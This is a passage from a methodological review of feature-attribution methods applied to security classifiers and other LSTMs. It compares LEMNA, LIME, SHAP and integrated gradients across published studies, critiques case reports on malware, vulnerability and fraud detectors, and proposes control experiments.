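The bound $S$ probably matters more. Warnecke and colleagues set it to 0.001 for sequences, so no two coefficients in a component can differ by more than that. If their surrogate represented each kept token as 1 and each masked token as 0, and masking all 50 tokens lowered the score from 1 to 0, the average coefficient would be about 0.02. No coefficient could then differ from the average by more than 0.001, or 5%, so the surrogate's output would depend almost entirely on how many tokens remained. This would explain why they saw so many of LEMNA's relevance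 values close to the maximum. Guo and colleagues used an even smaller bound, 0.0001, but applied it to byte values of up to 255.

Neither explanation accounts for the results on the PDF classifier. Both groups used the same features and set $S$ to 10,000, which effectively removes the constraint. Yet Warnecke and colleagues found that LIME did better than LEMNA, with a deletion area of 0.257 against 0.405, while in the earlier study LIME had performed no better than chance. The number of components is an unlikely cause, because three components leave more copies for each regression than six do. The networks also differed in size, and one test counted changed decisions while the other measured scores. These differences could change the size of the gap between LIME and LEMNA, but they are a less obvious reason for it to reverse.

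This leaves the implementations as a leading suspect. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own versions of both methods. A more recent comparison with LEMNA's published code comes from Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*. They too used the 135 PDF features, and LEMNA came out ahead of LIME on both measures that the two later studies share:

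| PDF classifier | LEMNA | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 overlap, Warnecke and colleagues | 0.304 | 0.446 |
| Top-10 overlap, Shreekumar and colleagues | 0.381 | 0.116 |
| Sparsity area, Warnecke and colleagues | 0.727 | 0.752 |
| Sparsity area, Shreekumar and colleagues | 0.970 | 0.785 |

LEMNA was also more stable than LIME on the other datasets where Shreekumar and colleagues ran both. Its overlap was 0.704 for phishing websites, compared with 0.559 for LIME, and 0.740 for network intrusions, compared with 0.419. LIME's overlap of 0.116 on the PDF data is barely above the 0.07 that two random selections of ten features would give.

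The original PDF explanations may not have come from the procedure that the LEMNA paper describes. In one of the paper's examples, three of the top five features used to explain why the network classified a file as malicious have the value zero in that file. Masked copies contain no information about such features. Either "nullify" meant something other than setting a feature to zero, or the explanation came from a different procedure, such as the fit to a set of real files described in the released code's README. In that case, the two groups used the same name for different methods.

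A rerun could settle much of this. It would apply both versions of LEMNA and both versions of LIME to the same trained networks, with the same copies and the same tests, and vary $S$ and the number of components one at a time. A run with a single component and a loose bound would show what the mixture contributes. Repeating the original function-start experiment on the unoptimised code would take about 12.5 million queries (500 copies of each of 25,040 sequences), which is manageable for a network with eight hidden units running on the researcher's own machine. The rerun couldn't show that the best-scoring method reveals what a detector uses on real programs, because every test would still rely on altered inputs. Checking that requires tests in which the correct answer has been planted in advance.

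### Do explanations point to the vulnerable lines?

*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether attributions can show a developer which line to fix after a vulnerability warning. The study includes three recurrent detectors, one of them a version of VulDeePecker. It also includes five attribution methods that work on sequences: LIME, SHAP, LRP, gradient × input and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network. It does not include LEMNA.

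The data came from SARD, a collection of test programs with known weaknesses, many of them repaired in a standard way, and the Fan dataset, which contains more than 10,000 vulnerable functions from real projects, together with their fixes. Cheng and colleagues explained only correct warnings and measured fidelity and coverage. Fidelity is the average fall in the predicted probability of a vulnerability after they altered the top $k$ tokens. Coverage is the share of the tokens in the lines changed by the fix that appear among those top $k$. They also computed the highest coverage that $k$ tokens could reach, since a fix often involves more than $k$ tokens.

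For VulDeePecker and seven tokens, the results were:

| Method | Fidelity, SARD | Coverage, SARD | Fidelity, real code | Coverage, real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Random tokens | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
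| Best possible | – | 0.83 | – | 0.23 |

LIME had the highest fidelity, consistent with its good deletion result in the earlier comparison. SHAP's ranking was clearly better than random here, so the poor result Warnecke and colleagues found may depend on their settings. On real code, altering the seven tokens LIME selected lowered the probability by 0.39, compared with 0.01 for random tokens. But LIME's tokens covered no more of the fix than random ones.

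Low coverage could mean that the attribution is wrong or that the detector relies on something other than the flaw. The high fidelity suggests the second explanation, because the selected tokens did affect the detector's score. In a further experiment that supports this interpretation, Cheng and colleagues repaired some of the vulnerable programs by hand, in ways that differed from the standard fixes in the dataset. The detectors still marked a significant portion of these programs as vulnerable, but raised fewer false alarms on the original fixes. They had apparently learned what fixed programs in the dataset look like, without learning what makes a program vulnerable.

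The labels also contribute to the low figures. Fixes in real projects often include unrelated changes, and researchers have found errors in the Fan dataset's record of which lines are vulnerable. SARD separates the lines that a fix changes from the line where the error takes effect. In one example, a program reserves 50 bytes and later tries to copy 99 bytes out of them, reading past the end. The copying line is the same in the safe version, so a detector cannot distinguish the two versions by that line alone, and a faithful attribution is unlikely to highlight it.

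These explanations would be of little use to a developer but important to an auditor. If altering tokens outside the fix removes the warning, the detector's accuracy on the test data may not carry over to new code. To recognize this, someone has to compare the attribution with independent knowledge of where the vulnerability is.

### Later comparisons on logs and feature data

For their survey *SoK*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained DeepLog, an LSTM that reads ten log events and predicts the next one, on the logs of a distributed file system. They applied seven attribution methods to one anomalous sequence. Gradients, gradient × input and DeepLIFT ranked the first event, of type 4, as most important. The other methods counted it as evidence against an anomaly, and integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion gave the most weight to an event of type 10.

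A security expert with more than ten years of experience sided with the second group and said event 4 should not have been a top choice. This was one expert's judgement of which events should matter in one sequence, and the LSTM may still have used event 4. The expert also asked about each method's confidence in its ranking, which the output did not show.

Bhusal and colleagues also averaged eight numerical measures for each method and concluded that gradient-based methods consistently outperformed those that alter the input. Their faithfulness scores, which correlate an element's attribution with the fall in probability when that element changes, support this less clearly. Integrated gradients scored highest at 0.777, but plain gradients scored lowest at 0.105. Occlusion, which alters the input, scored 0.676, slightly above the gradient-based DeepLIFT, while LIME scored 0.217 and SHAP 0.171.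 The measure suits occlusion, which calculates its attributions in nearly the same way.

XSEC, which Shreekumar and colleagues introduced in August 2026, builds explanation into the classifier instead of adding it post hoc. During training it learns masks that pick out small groups of features, and prototypes of typical patterns for each class. It classifies an input by comparing each group of features with its prototype, and explains the decision by adding up the masks of the best matches, weighted by similarity. It averaged 97.3% accuracy on five security datasets. On the PDF data it reached 98.95%, compared with 99.85% for an ordinary feed-forward network.

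XSEC's masks stay fixed after training, so its explanations are identical in every run. Although these explanations come from the classification process itself, occlusion did best in one faithfulness test, a version of the deduction test that replaces the selected features with random values. The comparison also seems to mix explanation quality with the network's sensitivity to changed features, because XSEC explains its own decisions while the post-hoc methods explain those of a separately trained network. If two explanations are equally good, the network whose predictions change more easily will get the better deduction result.

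All five datasets contain feature lists instead of sequences. One of XSEC's networks uses an LSTM, but that comparison excluded LEMNA because the implementation handles only two classes. XSEC is therefore an option for developers who can choose their architecture and have suitable features, but it can't explain the decisions of a recurrent detector already in use.

Shreekumar and colleagues also trained a transformer on each dataset and used its averaged attention weights as the explanation. The weights were perfectly stable, but XSEC consistently outperformed them in the faithfulness tests, so repeatable explanations were again not the most faithful. Bhusal and colleagues had already warned against relying on attention weights in security applications. Neither result shows how LIME or SHAP would perform on a transformer that reads bytes or logs.

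### What query-only access costs an outside auditor

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP for security, and LIME if the parameters are unavailable. An outside auditor often has to settle for the second choice. How much this costs depends on the system, as the deletion areas show:

| System | Size of the input | Integrated gradients | Best model-agnostic method (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
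| VulDeePecker | 50 tokens | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Mimicus+ | 135 features | 0.206 | 0.257 |
| Drebin+ | thousands of features | 0.446 | 0.580 |
| DAMD | up to about 520,000 instructions | 0.499 | 0.919 |

The gap between LIME and integrated gradients grows with the length of the input. For 50 tokens, 500 copies give LIME ten copies per coefficient, and it does as well as integrated gradients. A long Android app can have a thousand instructions per copy. Masking the instructions that LIME ranked highest hardly affected DAMD's score, and two runs shared only 4% of their top 50 instructions. An auditor of a detector that reads whole programs should first narrow the input to a region or group instructions into larger elements.

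More queries can reduce the instability. Increasing the number of copies from 500 to 5,000 cuts the sampling error in each coefficient by a factor of about three. Ten such runs, to measure the remaining spread, would take 50,000 queries for one decision. This can be impractical if the service charges per query or limits the query rate. If the service returns a decision without a score, each query also yields much less information.

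The comparison of six methods left out occlusion, an alternative that takes less computation. Occlusion needs 51 queries for a snippet of 50 tokens and gives the same result every time. It did well in both later studies, although their tests favour methods that alter the input. It misses elements that can substitute for one another, such as the four no-ops, so an auditor would also have to mask suspected groups together.

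Another option is to train a substitute network on the service's outputs and apply a white-box method to the substitute. Warnecke and colleagues tried this with Drebin+ and Mimicus+, using substitutes with one, two and three layers. LRP's top ten features for the substitutes overlapped with those for the original by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and 0.55 on Mimicus+, which they consider better than the model-agnostic methods' results. However, the Drebin+ substitutes agreed more with one another, at about 0.85, than with the original, so agreement among substitutes does not show that they rely on the same features as the original. Neither system is recurrent, and the experiment assumed unlimited queries.

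The auditor can also ask the developer to run a white-box method, then use queries to check the result. Masking the ten tokens the developer reports, and 20 random sets of ten for comparison, takes 22 queries including the original input. That is far fewer queries than computing a stable attribution from outside, and the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's calculation. The check can expose a ranking that does no better than chance, but it can't show that the developer has reported everything the detector uses.

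## Case reports: what attributions revealed about working classifiers

Case reports resemble security audits more than benchmarks do, because researchers use attributions to study one particular classifier. A report provides stronger evidence when something besides the attribution supports its finding. If the only support is that the explanation looks sensible, the report suggests what the classifier does but does not establish it.

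### A bank's detector of hijacked accounts

Bento and colleagues used TimeSHAP to study what the bank's detector of hijacked accounts had learned. Four of the five authors worked for Feedzai, the fraud-detection company where they ran the test. The data contained about 20 million events. The detector, a GRU network, caught 79.9% of the fraud in the test data at a false positive rate of 0.89%.

The TimeSHAP explanations covered the first alarm in every sequence that had one. On average, the latest event contributed 0.28 to the score, or 41% of the total, and earlier events contributed the other 59%. Averaging over many sequences removes much of the noise in single TimeSHAP runs, so this is reasonable evidence that the detector uses an account's history. The exact 41% is less informative because it depends on the average event that replaces the masked ones. The restriction to first alarms also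 probably raises it, because no earlier transaction in those sequences had pushed the score over the threshold.

In one flagged sequence of 286 events, nearly all the attribution went to the four events before the latest one: a change to the account settings (0.48), a login (0.05) and two transactions (0.09 and 0.24). Fraud analysts recognize a settings change followed by a login and a transaction as a typical takeover pattern. This confirms that thieves behave this way, but not that the detector responds to the order of events, because the attribution gives only one number per event. To test whether order matters, an auditor could swap the login and the settings change and score the sequence again.

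The latest transaction in that sequence received an attribution of only 0.001. Bento and colleagues infer that the detector already had enough information to identify the account as compromised. If so, its score for the previous event, also a transaction, should already have been high. This would be easy to check because the detector scores every transaction, but they don't report that score.

The client's age had an average contribution of 0.090, the third highest after transaction type and event type. This suggested that the detector might be unfair to older clients, and a later bias audit found a higher rate of false alarms for them. This finding has the best support of any in these case reports because the audit measured whether the alarms were correct, which is information that TimeSHAP doesn't use. The finding was also unwelcome to the vendor, which makes selective reporting less likely.

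Bento and colleagues describe the audit in one sentence, without figures. It confirmed the disparity but did not identify the cause, since other features that vary with age could produce the same disparity in a detector that never reads the age field. To test whether the age field is responsible, an auditor could take legitimate sequences from older clients, replace the age with the average, and count how many false alarms disappear. A bank could have run the original audit without any attribution, because it requires only decisions, outcomes and ages, but the TimeSHAP results were a reason to look at age.

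TimeSHAP also gave two features an attribution of zero in every sequence. Bento and colleagues checked the raw data and found that both features were constant. This is useful to know about the data, but the zeros don't show whether the detector is sensitive to these features, because masking replaces a constant feature with the same value. If either feature begins to vary after deployment, the detector may well respond to it.

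### Compiler conventions and misleading bytes

Guo and colleagues present 15 decisions by their function-start detectors. Four match well-known compiler conventions, five illustrate what they call new knowledge, and six are errors.

The first convention is the three-byte sequence 55 89 e5, which saves the caller's frame pointer and sets up a new one. LEMNA highlighted the bytes after 55, and Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector has learned a "golden rule" of reverse engineering. But they also count that 95% of functions in unoptimised code begin with these three bytes. A method that always highlighted the two bytes after the function start, without querying the detector, would therefore reproduce the rule in 95% of cases. At the next optimisation level, highlighting the byte before the start would pick out a return instruction about 74% of the time. LEMNA's recovery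 of these conventions is therefore weak evidence about the detector.

The examples of new knowledge can be interpreted in two ways. One example is `_start`, a small function that the linker adds to programs and that always begins with the bytes 31 ed 5e. LEMNA attributed the detection of this function to ed 5e. Guo and colleagues regard this as a rule that would be impractical to compile by hand, but the detector may simply have memorised the function. Memorisation is plausible because Koo and colleagues found many duplicate functions in the standard corpus.

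For one of the errors, the published examples contain some accidental confirmation. The detector for unoptimised code found `_start` in one program and missed it in another:

| Bytes before the function | Function start | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|
| e9 00 f9 ff ff | 31 ed 5e | Marks 31 |
| e9 50 fd ff ff | 31 ed 5e | Misses 31 |

LEMNA attributed the miss to the bytes 50 fd. Those are the only two bytes printed in the paper that differ between the cases, although Guo and colleagues do not make the comparison. Both sequences come from real programs, so off-distribution inputs are not a concern. However, the detector reads up to 200 bytes, and the bytes not printed may also differ. Replacing 50 fd with 00 f9 in the second program and querying the detector once would show whether 50 fd caused the miss.

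The comparison also casts doubt on the reason Guo and colleagues give for the miss. They write that this jump instruction almost always appears in the middle of functions, which misled the detector. But e9 begins a jump in both programs, and the detector found the function in the first. If LEMNA identified the right bytes, the detector was responding to the distance of the jump, and an analyst who accepted the published reason would misunderstand how to fix the detector.

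In three other cases, LEMNA attributed the detector's output to padding instructions. One was a correct function start. The other two were false ones, with similar padding where the compiler had aligned a block of code inside a function. This is what we would expect if the detector relies on padding wherever it occurs. But these are selected examples, and Guo and colleagues don't say how many of the detector's other false alarms follow padding.

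### Retraining on altered samples

Guo and colleagues then used the explanations to repair the classifiers. For each error, they took the five features that LEMNA held most responsible and replaced them with random values. They made a few such samples per error, added them to the training data and retrained the network for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. The number of errors fell for all five classifiers:

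| Classifier | Missed, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Function starts, no optimisation (O0) | 3 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Function starts, O1 | 48 → 23 | 33 → 29 |
| Function starts, O2 | 107 → 59 | 129 → 62 |
| Function starts, O3 | 83 → 15 | 41 → 39 |
| Malicious PDF files | 28 → 10 | 13 → 5 |

Wrong explanations should lead to useless repairs, so these results give the explanations some support, but the experiment has no control. Guo and colleagues report no run in which they replaced five randomly chosen bytes, and none in which they trained for 40 more epochs without new samples. Either might also have reduced the errors. Extra examples of difficult cases often help a classifier, whichever bytes the researcher has changed in them.

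A more serious problem is that Guo and colleagues may have retrained the network on close copies of its test inputs. The PDF test set contained 3,000 files, half of them malicious, and the original network found 98.13% of the malicious ones. It therefore missed 28, which matches the "before" figure in the table, so the table counts errors on the original test set. Guo and colleagues describe making new samples for each of the classifier's errors and name no other set that those errors could come from. If they used the errors in the table, the new samples were nearly identical to test inputs. Changing five bytes in a sequence of 200 leaves 97.5% of it unchanged. The retrained network could have corrected many of its errors by memorizing those sequences.

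They also varied the number of new samples at O2. Adding more samples for each false alarm reduced false alarms but could increase misses, and adding more for each miss had the opposite effect. For the table, they chose a setting that balanced the two kinds of error. An ordinary shift in the network's preference for one class would produce the same trade-off, but it would not explain why both kinds of error fell at the chosen setting.

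A fair test would retrain three copies of the detector: one on samples with LEMNA's five bytes replaced, one on samples with five random bytes replaced, and one on the original data alone. It would then count each copy's errors on programs not used in the repair. The result would support LEMNA only if the first copy made fewer errors than the second. Until someone runs that comparison, the fall from 107 misses to 59 shows only that retraining can change the errors on a known set of programs.

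### Artefacts in malware and vulnerability data

Warnecke and colleagues found features unrelated to security in the explanations for all four of their systems. For the PDF detector, they listed the features that integrated gradients ranked in the top five most often and compared how common each was in the two classes. Four of them show how differently such a list can be interpreted:

| Feature | Harmless files | Malicious files | Counts towards |
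|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript objects | 6.0% | 88.0% | Malicious |
| Fonts | 98.4% | 20.8% | Harmless |
| Trailer sections | 89.3% | 97.7% | Malicious |
| Average position of pages | 100.0% | 100.0% | Malicious |

JavaScript is a plausible sign of an attack, since malicious PDF files often use it to run code. The frequencies independently confirm that it separates the classes. A rule that flagged only the files with JavaScript would correctly classify 91% of the files in this dataset, half of which are malicious. Warnecke and colleagues worry that an attacker could evade the detector by avoiding JavaScript or disguising it.

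Their own figures allow a rough check of that worry. The test data contained about 1,250 malicious files, an estimated 150 of them without JavaScript. The detector found 99.8% of the malicious files, so it missed two or three. Even if all of those lacked JavaScript, it caught about 98% of the files without it. It evidently uses other features, such as missing fonts. The attribution alone therefore exaggerates how much the detector depends on JavaScript, although an attacker who avoided JavaScript and made the rest of the file look ordinary might still succeed.

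The position of the pages, by contrast, cannot help to separate the classes, because the detector converts every non-zero value to 1 and this feature therefore equals 1 in practically every file. It receives credit only because its background value is 0, which practically no file has. TimeSHAP gave constant features exactly zero because it used the average as its background. Neither result measures how the classifier would react to a change in the feature, and an auditor who trusted the page-position result would report an artefact that has no effect on any decision in the dataset.

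For harmless Android apps, the explanations often highlighted a combination of three features: a touchscreen, an entry in the app launcher and permission to use the internet. All three are also common in malicious apps, so Warnecke and colleagues consider the combination an artefact. In the example where SHAP returned only zeros for a harmless app, plain gradients highlighted this combination, which an auditor using only SHAP would have missed.

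White-box methods supplied much of this evidence for practical reasons. To find a pattern across a dataset, a researcher needs thousands of explanations, each short enough to inspect. Integrated gradients could explain 10,000 PDF files in about half a second, whereas LEMNA would take more than seven hours, not counting queries to the classifier. LIME would need only about five minutes, but it was unstable and did poorly on long Android programs.

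The Android bytecode detector provides the best-supported positive finding. LRP and integrated gradients highlighted the same sequence of instructions in every sample of the GoldDream malware family. Warnecke and colleagues found this sequence in the method that intercepts text messages and phone calls so that the malware can send them to an external server. Because inspecting the code is a check independent of the attributions, the detector probably does react to part of the malicious routine. However, all members of the family share that routine, so the network may recognise this particular code but miss a new program that steals messages in another way.

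The tokens highlighted for the vulnerability detector VulDeePecker included many semicolons, brackets and equality signs. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that the detector seems to overfit its training data. The attribution could also be wrong about these tokens. A follow-up test could add redundant brackets or empty statements to a snippet, which changes the tokens but not what the program does. If the score changes, the detector is sensitive to punctuation that has nothing to do with the vulnerability. The additions must not push other tokens out of the 50-token window, because losing those tokens could also change the score.

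Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, carried out another kind of follow-up on an XGBoost detector of attacks against internet-connected devices. The model's built-in importance measure was heavily concentrated on one feature, called Number, whose median was 10 for harmless traffic and 100 for attacks. Such round values raise the suspicion that the feature reflects how the data was recorded, though Tolay leaves this open. When Tolay removed the feature and retrained the model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.985597 to 0.985574.

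This experiment shows that a detector can perform almost as well without the feature, so the developer could drop it. The original detector may still rely on it heavily, because a retrained model can learn to use substitutes. The result also doesn't rule out a problem with the dataset, since the substitutes may carry traces of the same recording procedure. To find out what a deployed detector uses, an auditor has to change the input without modifying the detector.

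### Chemical faults and loan applications

Two reports from 2026 apply attributions to LSTMs outside security. In both, the researchers had useful knowledge of the system that produced the data but no ground truth for what the network used.

In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) used SHAP and integrated gradients to explain an LSTM that identifies faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. They averaged the attributions over the first 100 samples after each fault began. When the reactor's cooling water was disturbed, both methods highlighted the reactor temperature and the cooling valve. When the supply of one reactant was lost, both highlighted the valve that controls that supply. Because the simulation introduced known faults, we can be sure that the highlighted variables lie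 near the physical cause.

The methods disagreed on four of the 20 faults. When the composition of a feed varied, SHAP favoured the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients favoured two variables of the reactor's cooling system. Gravanis and colleagues judge SHAP more informative, because its variables departed further from normal operation and are probably closer to the root cause. This supports using SHAP to locate a fault in the plant, but it doesn't show that SHAP is more faithful to the LSTM, which may have recognised the fault from the reactor's cooling system.

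Their account of this fault also omits the temperature of the stripper, another part of the plant, although its normalised SHAP score of −3.19 was larger in magnitude than the separator variable's 2.28. They do not report directly testing the disputed variables by holding each at its normal value and checking whether the LSTM still identified the fault.

Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, tested their explanations on the model. Their LSTM reads the first 30 events of a loan application and predicts whether it will end in acceptance or cancellation. They split the events into segments at unusual transitions, then use KernelSHAP to give each segment a value. Segments in which the lender created repeated offers pushed the prediction towards cancellation, and the last offer often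 had the largest effect.

One test of the attribution values replaced the top-ranked segments, which covered 40% of each sequence, with averages from the training data. This changed the score by 77% for applications that the model predicted would be cancelled, while replacing the other segments changed it by less than 1%. Accepted applications that the model wrongly predicted would fail also often contained several offers. These results are good evidence that the model uses repeated offers.

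Sahatova and colleagues go further and suggest that repeated offers may reveal a bottleneck in the lender's process. But the lender may make another offer because the customer is already losing interest. The lender could first compare cancellation rates for applications with one, two and three offers, which needs no neural network. To learn whether an extra offer causes cancellations, it would have to vary its offer policy.

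*EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) chooses which malware decisions need human review using the model's confidence, related measures of uncertainty, and disagreement among several models. The introduction proposes using explanation stability as part of the evidence for that choice, but the system records the stability of SHAP's top features only as a diagnostic. The system accepted 93.12% of samples automatically, and 99.86% of those decisions were correct, but this result is not evidence for routing by stability. Testing that would require adding the stability measure to the routing and checking whether errors fell without sending more cases to review. The data are also tabular, so the result may not extend to recurrent detectors.

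### Why published explanations look convincing

Researchers usually publish the explanations that make sense. Guo and colleagues grouped identical explanations and picked the "most representative" ones, without reporting what share of all explanations matched a known rule. They had 25,040 test sequences for the unoptimised code alone. If a worthless method produced a convincing explanation by luck once in a thousand attempts, it would still produce about 25 from that set, more than the 15 in the paper. A few good examples therefore show that a method can produce them, but are little help in judging the next explanation an auditor sees.

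How researchers interpret the examples adds to the problem. Guo and colleagues counted an explanation in the detector's favour when it matched a convention, and called it new knowledge when it was unfamiliar but made sense. When the detector was wrong, they took the highlighted bytes as the reason for the error. None of these outcomes could have counted against LEMNA. A nonsensical explanation could have, but a researcher can always blame a badly trained detector, as Warnecke and colleagues did with the semicolons. They had some justification, because they had measured the methods' accuracy separately.

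A fraud analyst who sees a familiar takeover pattern in an explanation has little reason to ask whether the detector used it, and may trust the next alert more. Experts can also interpret an explanation using information the classifier did not have. Warnecke and colleagues describe a code snippet in which an analyst would interpret two highlighted tokens as buffer sizes of 50 and 100 characters. VulDeePecker had replaced both numbers with placeholders before passing the code to its network, so the network could not have compared the sizes.

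Expert approval, whether at the bank or from the single expert Bhusal and colleagues consulted, does not show whether attributions improve decisions. An experiment could test this by giving some analysts real attributions and others the same attributions with the scores shuffled, then asking both groups to predict whether the detector would still raise an alarm after a specified change to the input. If both groups did equally well, the real attributions would not have helped the analysts predict the detector's behavior, even if experts found them convincing.

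Choosing cases at random before computing any explanations would remove much of the selection, and so would reporting failures. Sahatova and colleagues reported one with a second log, from a Dutch municipality. It contained 283 activities, and almost every sequence divided into segments differently, so they could not identify any distinct behaviour. Yet the attributions appeared faithful to the model, passing the masking test at least as well as those for the loans. Replacing the top segments changed the score by 97% for one of the two predicted classes, and replacing the rest changed it by less than 1%.
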